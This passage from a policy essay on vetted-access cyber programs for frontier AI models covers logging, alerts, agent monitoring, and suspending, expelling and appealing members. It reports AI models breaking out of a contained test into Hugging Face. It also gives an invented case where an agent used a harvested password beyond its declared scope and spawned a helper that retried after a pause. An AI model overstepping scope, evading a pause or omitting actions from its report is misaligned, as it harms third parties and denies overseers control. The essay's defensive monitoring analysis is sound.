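With Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, Anthropic's automated systems analyze a rolling window of the customer's traffic for serious misuse and signs of stolen credentials. Customers can hold the encryption keys themselves. Anthropic's *What are customer-managed encryption keys (CMEK)?* says that the cloud provider's audit logs record each operation Anthropic performs with those keys, so a customer can check for unexpected use. At the start of December 2026, Anthropic's developer documentation listed Enterprise Frontier Safeguards for eligible organizations, but the Cyber Verification Program still described it as not generally available.

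Customers lose some features under this system. For example, they can't submit new jobs to Anthropic's service for processing requests in large batches, which would inconvenience a team that wants to scan thousands of files overnight.

OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing in August 2026 and planned to start rolling it out in September. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) explains that customers can investigate alerts in their own systems and choose what to share if they appeal. OpenAI lists Private Safety Processing as a condition only for GPT-6 Cyber, so a Red member with zero data retention could apparently write exploits with GPT-5.6-Cyber while OpenAI's systems checked each interaction separately.

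Sending flags to the customer works well if someone has stolen the customer's key, because the customer wants to stop the thief, but it works badly if the person who receives the flag is the one misusing the model. Peter Williams supervised his company's search for whoever was stealing its exploits while he was selling them himself, and he could have dismissed a flag about his own requests. Anthropic's announcement leaves open whether Anthropic also learns of a flag that a customer ignores.

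OpenAI learns of the alarm and can act, but its staff can't see what caused it without the member's help. In the million-session example, more than nine in ten alarms were false, so an operator that cut off members because of a flag alone would mostly hurt honest ones. An appeal depends on evidence that the member chooses to share, and a dishonest member could edit it first. In *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, who leads the OpenAI team that builds this kind of infrastructure, lists appeals and incidents among the challenges of such designs.

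OpenAI has a stronger option called Safety Retention. If it needs to investigate or prevent severe risks, it can withdraw zero retention for a particular customer and model, and let its staff read content that classifiers flag. It tells the customer in writing beforehand, which is fair to an honest company but would also warn a dishonest one to stop before retention begins.

An operator could fix several of these weaknesses without reading more of its members' work:

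- **Send every flag to two places.** The operator gets the type and severity, and the member names a recipient who neither uses the model nor manages anyone who does.
- **Prevent deletion.** The member keeps the logs in storage that nobody, including its own administrators, can edit or erase for 30 days.
- **Keep a hash of the flagged content.** If the member later shares the session, the operator can confirm that nobody has changed it.

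A member could still refuse to share a flagged session. In the Analysis tier, the operator could accept that and watch the account more closely. In the Exploit and Critical tiers, the operator should make sharing the flagged part a condition of access, because an unexplained attack on a real target is too dangerous to leave unresolved. The member could redact client names first, as long as the operator also kept hashes of the separate parts.

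Neither company's design helps solo researchers much. Anthropic built its system for enterprises, and OpenAI's doesn't cover consumer ChatGPT plans, as The Next Web notes. A solo researcher who pays for her own subscription therefore has to trust the operator with her logs, while a bank can keep its logs in-house.

### The dispute over Daybreak Blue sessions

In late October 2026 OpenAI told Daybreak Blue members that it would start training its models on some of their sessions on 29 November. Cornelißen (2026), in *OpenAI trainiert mit Daybreak-Blue-Sitzungen*, reports that the change applied only to personal accounts, not to business or enterprise customers. Until then, individual members' sessions had stayed out of training automatically, because these members must turn on Advanced Account Security, which switches off the setting that lets OpenAI improve its models with their conversations.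 Under the new policy OpenAI would train on some sessions even with that setting off.

According to the email, OpenAI wanted the data "to improve our models, including to help strengthen safeguards against cyber misuse." Johnson reports that some users were angry because they feared OpenAI would train models on their work and then compete with their businesses. After the criticism, OpenAI offered an opt-out.

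Fouad Matin, a safety lead at OpenAI, told Johnson that members could continue to opt out of model training. He said the message was meant to ensure that OpenAI could use data from high-risk activity for safety, and that OpenAI would use the data to prevent abuse, not to train models on defenders' work.

That is much narrower than the email, which presented safeguards as one example of improving the models. Members had good reason to read the email as permission for general training. Matin's explanation also suggests that OpenAI may still use sessions for safety purposes after a member opts out of training, so opting out may not keep a session entirely private.

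OpenAI legitimately needs some of this data. A classifier learns to tell honest testers from attackers by training on examples of both, and better examples could reduce the false alarms that members complain about. But safety training can also leak secrets, so someone has to remove the details of any unpatched flaw from a researcher's session before the data is used to train any model.

A program should ask members for separate permission to train models on their logs, including for safety training, and should admit people who refuse. Members have to accept some monitoring because the operator can't run the program safely without it. But they shouldn't have to hand over their research methods as training data to be admitted, especially when larger customers don't.

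### Watching the agent as well as the member

Members increasingly give a model a goal and let it work alone for hours. The member's instructions may then be proper even if the model's actions are not. This happened in July 2026, when OpenAI's models left a contained test and broke into Hugging Face. Nobody had asked them to attack the company, so a reviewer who read only the instructions would have found nothing wrong.

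Siddik reports that the incident involved thousands of actions. Nobody can read that many in real time, but an automated check can at least compare every system the agent contacts with the declared scope. Suppose an agent is testing 40 servers overnight and makes 4,000 connections. Of these, 3,990 go to those servers, nine go to a site that supplies software packages, and one goes to a database belonging to the client's accountant. The operator can approve the package site in advance and pause the agent before it opens the database.

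The operator should pause the agent before it connects, because by morning it may have copied the accountant's files. This will sometimes interrupt legitimate work, such as reading a public manual. The operator could let agents read public pages and stop them only when they try to log in, send an exploit or change something outside the scope.

An agent's own account of its work isn't enough, since an agent that ignores its limits may also leave things out of its report. Members in the upper tiers should record network traffic on a separate machine that the agent can't reach. The hosted workspace proposed for solo researchers would let the operator record the traffic itself. Siddik also recommends testing every route out of the environment before a run, preserving both the network records and the transcript, and deciding in advance who can pause the agent and who notifies outsiders.

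Both companies have begun to monitor agents as well as users. According to Johnson, OpenAI has added monitoring for rule-breaking by GPT-6 Cyber. OpenAI also designed Private Safety Processing partly to detect an agent that keeps working after someone tells it to stop. Anthropic says it wants to detect both autonomous misbehavior and deliberate misuse.

The operator should label an alarm about an agent differently from one about a person. If an honest tester's agent strays onto a stranger's server, she needs to know within minutes so that she can stop it and warn the owner. But she may not hear about it until a reviewer has investigated her if the operator treats the alarm as a sign of her own misconduct.

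## Suspending and expelling members

When an alarm goes off, the operator often has to act before it knows the cause. It can suspend a member's access without deciding whether she did anything wrong, but it should expel her only after finding that she did.

### Three grounds for removal

A member's access can end because she no longer meets an entry condition, because she broke a rule, or because she may be attacking someone. These call for different evidence and different treatment:

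| | Lapsed condition | Broken rule | Suspected attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | A lost security key | Lending a login, testing out of scope | An exploit sent to a stranger's server |
| Evidence needed | An automatic check of the account | Records, plus the member's answer | To suspend, one specific and credible sign. To expel, strong evidence from at least two kinds of record |
| Speed | At once if the account is easier to steal, otherwise after two weeks' warning | Days, unless the breach is continuing | Minutes to suspend, up to 30 days to decide |
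| Notice | Which condition lapsed and how to fix it | The allegation, before any penalty | The reason for the suspension, as soon as it starts |
| Way back | Automatic once the member fixes it | A warning, or a fixed period in a lower tier | Full access if cleared, and no return for years if not |

OpenAI notifies individual members which requirement they no longer meet, and losing access to Daybreak doesn't affect their ordinary ChatGPT accounts. When a member loses her security key, OpenAI has a good reason to repeat the ID check, because a thief might have swapped her key for his own. It has much less reason to repeat her eligibility review, since losing a key isn't evidence of dishonesty.

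Rule-breaking varies in seriousness. A warning is enough for a tester who lends her login to an approved colleague for an afternoon, which makes the logs less reliable. The operator should expel a tester who sells her login, even for a first offense, because she has let in people nobody checked.

### Why suspension should be quick and expulsion slow

The US government makes a similar distinction when it stops doing business with a contractor. Under its procurement rule on suspension, *9.407-1 General*, an official can suspend a contractor on "adequate evidence" if the government needs immediate protection. The official considers the amount and credibility of the information and whether anything corroborates the main allegations. Debarment, the longer exclusion, typically requires a preponderance of the evidence, meaning the misconduct more likely than not occurred, according to the law firm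 Bradley (2026). A comparison on PocketLaw says officials usually notify a contractor promptly after suspending it, but they give notice before debarring it.

An AI operator can calculate how likely it must be that a member is attacking to justify suspending them. Let *p* be the chance that the member is attacking, *A* the harm an attacker could do in the time the suspension would last, and *H* the harm the suspension would do to an honest member. Suspending is worthwhile if *pA* is greater than (1 − *p*)*H*, or equivalently if *p* is greater than *H* / (*A* + *H*).

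If an attacker could do five times as much harm as wrongly suspending a member would, the operator should suspend a member when the chance that he is an attacker is above 17%. If an attacker could do 100 times as much harm, a 1% chance is enough. In the earlier example of a million sessions, about 9% of the classifier's alarms were real. A 9% chance justifies a suspension if the alarm concerns a live attack on a hospital, but not if it concerns an ordinary request for an exploit.

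The operator can also reduce *H* by suspending one login instead of the whole firm. Under the procurement rule, a suspension covers every division of a company unless the decision limits it. That would be a bad default for an AI program, because one tester's mistake could stop 74 colleagues from working.

Expulsion is less urgent than suspension because a suspended member already has no access to the model. Expelling her today instead of in two weeks prevents no further misuse, so the operator gains almost nothing by deciding early on weak evidence.

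A suspension risks becoming an expulsion that nobody had to justify. Bradley warns that even a temporary suspension can immediately and severely affect a contractor's ability to win work. US procurement rules exclude a contractor as soon as an official sends a notice of *proposed* debarment. In a rulemaking published by Justia (2025), one commenter objected that such a debarment is really "imposed", and most commenters on the issue wanted the immediate exclusion removed.

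An AI operator should therefore assign a person to each suspension within an hour in the upper tiers and within a day in the Analysis tier. It should reach a decision within 30 days. If it needs longer, for example because the police have asked it to wait, someone not involved in the case should approve the extension.

If the operator ends up thinking misuse is more likely than not but still has real doubts, it should move the member to the Analysis tier, where she can do less damage. It should expel members only when the evidence is strong.

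### An invented incident, hour by hour

Northgate is an imaginary testing firm with 12 approved users in the Exploit tier. It has declared a test of a logistics company's 60 servers. On Friday evening one of its testers, Samira, starts an agent and goes home.

- **02:10:** The agent tries to log in to a payroll company's server, which is not one of the 60. An automated check blocks the attempt and pauses the agent.
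- **02:12:** Another session using Samira's credential tries the same server. The system blocks it, suspends the credential and preserves both sessions. Northgate's other 11 users keep their access.
- **02:15:** Samira and Northgate's independent security contact receive the time, the target and a number to call.
- **02:40:** The operator's on-call reviewer sees that both sessions came from Samira's usual laptop and network. That makes a copied key less likely, but an intruder could be controlling the laptop. No other Northgate user has tried to reach the payroll company, so the reviewer doesn't suspend the firm.
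- **03:00:** The reviewer notices that the agent had a working password for the payroll server. She warns the payroll company to change it, without naming Northgate.
- **08:30:** The security contact answers the phone. He collects Samira's laptop and sends the operator Northgate's own network records, which the agent couldn't alter.

By mid-morning the operator has enough records to compare four explanations:

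| Cause | What would point to it | What the operator should do |
|---|---|---|
| Theft | A new device, malware on the laptop, or activity that Samira can't explain | Issue a new credential once the laptop is clean |
| Dishonest employee | Instructions from Samira that name the payroll server or disguise it | Keep her suspended, give her a chance to answer, and expel her if the evidence holds up |
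| Agent's error | Instructions limited to the 60 servers, and a target that the agent chose itself | Restore access once the firm has blocked other connections |
| Paperwork gap | Permission from the payroll company that predates the test | Correct the declared scope and restore access the same day |

The logistics company's word wouldn't be enough to show that only the paperwork was missing, because the company can't authorize an attack on someone else's server.

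At 13:00 the reviewer finds that the agent took the payroll password from a file on one of the 60 servers and tried it, although Samira's instructions listed only those servers. The agent had also started a helper agent, which made another attempt after the first was paused. The laptop shows no sign of an intruder. Northgate blocks all connections outside the 60 servers, and the operator restores Samira's credential at 15:00 with a warning about her setup.

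She has lost just under 13 hours, most of them overnight. If the operator had waited for proof before acting, a thief could have used the credential all night. Expelling anyone whose credential touched an undeclared server would have removed an honest tester over her agent's mistake.

The incident would be harder to resolve if Northgate's contact hadn't answered, or if the records had fit two explanations equally well. In either case, the operator should keep Samira's credential suspended and let her colleagues continue, unless there are signs that a manager is involved or the firm is hiding something.

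### Discretion or an appeal

Both AI companies reserve the right to withdraw access at their sole discretion, and they have some good reasons. An operator can't list every kind of misuse in advance, and a detailed explanation could teach an attacker how to avoid detection next time. An operator that has to defend each removal may also hesitate to remove a member when it should.

Appeals take staff time as well. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts across all its services in the first half of 2026 and received 398,000 appeals, according to Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting*. Reviewing them at 15 minutes each would occupy about 100 people for the whole six months.

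That workload is much smaller in a vetted-access program. If a program with 10,000 members expels 100 a year and all of them appeal, a reviewer who spends five hours on each case needs about a quarter of a working year.

The best argument for appeals is that operators make mistakes. Anthropic overturned 42,000 bans in those six months, or about 11% of the number of appeals, and 1,700 in the previous six months after 52,000 appeals, or about 3%. These figures don't give the share of all bans that were wrong, because most banned users never appealed, and they aren't specific to the cyber program. Even a 3% reversal rate is too high to treat the first decision as final.

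Anthropic's *Safeguards Warnings and Appeals* says that people with banned accounts can appeal through a form. The company's guidance for its Cyber Verification Program describes no appeal for members who lose access. Members who have built their work around the model deserve at least the same right to appeal as ordinary subscribers, because they may lose access halfway through a client's test.

OpenAI already accepts a stricter standard in its European terms. As quoted by ConductAtlas, they allow it to suspend a user if it determines, "acting reasonably and objectively", that one of the listed grounds applies. The company could adopt the same wording for Daybreak and still be able to act quickly.

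The disagreement is mostly about whether an operator can give useful reasons without revealing its detection methods. US procurement rules suggest it can. According to SamSearch, a suspension notice must describe the alleged misconduct in enough detail for the contractor to respond, but need not reveal the government's evidence. The contractor then has 30 days to reply, and can often bring witnesses if the facts are disputed.

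An AI operator could tell Samira that her credential tried to log in to a payroll server at 02:10, without revealing how its software linked the two sessions. She would know what to explain, and an attacker would learn little he didn't already know.

Someone who played no part in the original decision should hear the appeal, see all the evidence and have the power to reverse the decision. For expulsions from the Exploit and Critical tiers, that person should come from outside the company and sign a confidentiality agreement. The operator should answer the appeal within ten working days, and the member should stay suspended until it does.

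### What European law already requires

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a solely automated decision that has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Exceptions include decisions necessary for a contract, but a company that relies on this exception must still let the person ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

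In the most relevant case, Uber had closed four drivers' accounts for alleged fraud. Uber told the Amsterdam Court of Appeal that its software had only flagged the drivers and that two employees had made the final decisions. In April 2023 the court ruled against Uber over three of the drivers. BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment* explains that Uber couldn't show how its employees had influenced the result, or that anyone had asked those drivers for their side. Fountain Court (2023) reports that the court said the human review was not "much more than a purely symbolic act". The fourth driver lost on this point because Uber had interviewed him before closing his account.

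Uber also argued that explaining its methods would reveal trade secrets and help people evade its fraud checks. The court did not accept this as a reason to refuse all explanation. Uber had to give drivers enough information to understand or challenge the decision, according to WageIndicator's *April 2023*. A court later ordered Uber to pay €584,000 for failing to comply, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023).

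An AI operator could have the same problem if software expels a member and an employee merely clicks "approve". A European bounty hunter who depends on the model for her income would have a good argument that expulsion affects her significantly. A hobbyist's argument would be weaker, and a company can't invoke Article 22 because only individuals have that right. A pause of a few minutes before a person reviews the case is less likely than a permanent ban to count as a significant effect. How courts would treat access to an AI model is still uncertain.

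Article 22 may change. The European Commission proposed loosening it in November 2025, but a draft from the Council, which represents the member states, dropped that change, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The Council agreed its negotiating position in October 2026. Parliament hadn't yet agreed its own, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, so the existing rule still applies.

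### What expulsion cannot undo

An expelled member keeps every exploit she saved. The operator can make these less useful by checking her logged sessions for unpatched flaws and warning the affected vendors. With only 30 days of logs, the operator can't do this for exploits she obtained earlier.

Cutting off a customer is harder when the capability is on the customer's machine, as it is with the commercial attack tools Cobalt Strike and Brute Ratel. Penetration testers and criminals both use these tools after getting into a network, to control the machines they have reached and move to others.

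Brute Ratel's developer, Chetan Nayak, required customers to have a business email address and pass a check of their work history, according to NetSec.News. But Nayak said that a client's disgruntled employee leaked a license. Attackers also reportedly set up sham American companies to pass the checks, as SANS describes. Nayak could still revoke a license once he learned that a criminal was using it.

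He lost much of that power in September 2022, when someone uploaded a full copy of the software to VirusTotal, a site for checking suspicious files. *Brute Ratel cracked and shared across the Cybercriminal Underground* (BushidoToken, 2022) reported that criminals were soon sharing a version that ran without an activation key. He could not disable that version by revoking a license.

The leak was less damaging than many people feared. In *The Phantom Menace*, Gallagher found fewer than 20 separate detections of Brute Ratel among customers of the security company Sophos between September 2022 and March 2023, compared with thousands for Cobalt Strike. He suggests that the leak also helped defenders, who could study the software and learn to block it. Nayak's efforts to protect later versions may have helped too. Controlling updates still has some value after a leak, because the stolen version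 becomes outdated.

Cobalt Strike had been leaking for much longer. In 2023 its maker, Fortra, began a campaign with Microsoft and a health-sector security group to curb unauthorized copies. Fortra's *Update Stopping Cybercriminals from Abusing Cobalt Strike* reports that the number of unauthorized copies seen in use fell by 80% in two years. The partners seized more than 200 web domains. In a separate police operation, investigators reported 690 internet addresses to service providers in 27 countries and got 593 taken down. Fortra is measuring its own success, but even by its figures, the work took years and didn't eliminate the copies.

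A company that hosts an AI model can cut off a member in minutes, and the member is left with no copy of the model. But exploits the model has already written, like the cracked copies of Brute Ratel, keep working without permission until someone fixes the flaws they target or learns to detect them.

An expelled attacker can reapply under another name, so the operator should compare new applicants' documents, devices and payment details with those of expelled members. A match is only a reason to investigate, because an honest applicant may live with an expelled member or have bought that person's old laptop.

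An expelled member may switch to an open-weight model. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (Zhuo, Ding and colleagues, 2026) argues that access controls stop working once capable models are widely available. Expulsion is still useful, because an attacker who has to use a weaker model will fail more often. As open models catch up, expulsion will hinder attackers less and do less harm to wrongly expelled defenders.

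### Should labs share their bans?

An attacker expelled by one lab can apply to another that knows nothing about him. The US government closes this gap for contractors by applying one agency's suspension throughout the executive branch, unless an agency head gives compelling written reasons to keep doing business with the company.

Whether AI labs should also share a list of expelled members depends heavily on how accurate their expulsions are. Suppose several labs together expel 100 people a year, of whom 90 are attackers and 10 are honest. If a shared list cuts the number of those attackers who get into another lab from 30 to 5, it stops 25 attackers but shuts 10 honest people out of every lab. If only 50 of the 100 were attackers, the same list would stop about 14 attackers and shut out 50 honest people.

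A shared ban also removes a check on mistakes. If one lab wrongly expels a researcher, another may admit her after reviewing her case itself, but not if it automatically copies the ban. A lab might also expel someone partly because she embarrassed it, for example by publishing a way around its safeguards, and an automatic ban would then punish her across the industry. Competitors who agree to refuse the same customers could also face problems under competition law.

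Labs should still share technical warnings immediately. A stolen key, a forged company registration or the address of a server used in an attack can help another lab stop the same intruder, and the warning needn't accuse a named member of anything.

Labs should add a person's name to a shared list only after a finding of deliberate attack or identity fraud, and only once the person has lost an appeal or missed the deadline to file one. Suspensions, lost keys and accidental scope violations don't belong on the list. Each entry should state the type of misconduct and the strength of the evidence, and should expire after three years unless a lab reviews and renews it. The lab that made the entry should tell the person which companies received it and send any correction to all of them within a day.

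Each lab that receives an entry should investigate before refusing the applicant, and should be free to admit her if it disagrees with the entry. An attacker may occasionally get through this way, but an automatic ban could keep an honest researcher from working with the best tools for years.
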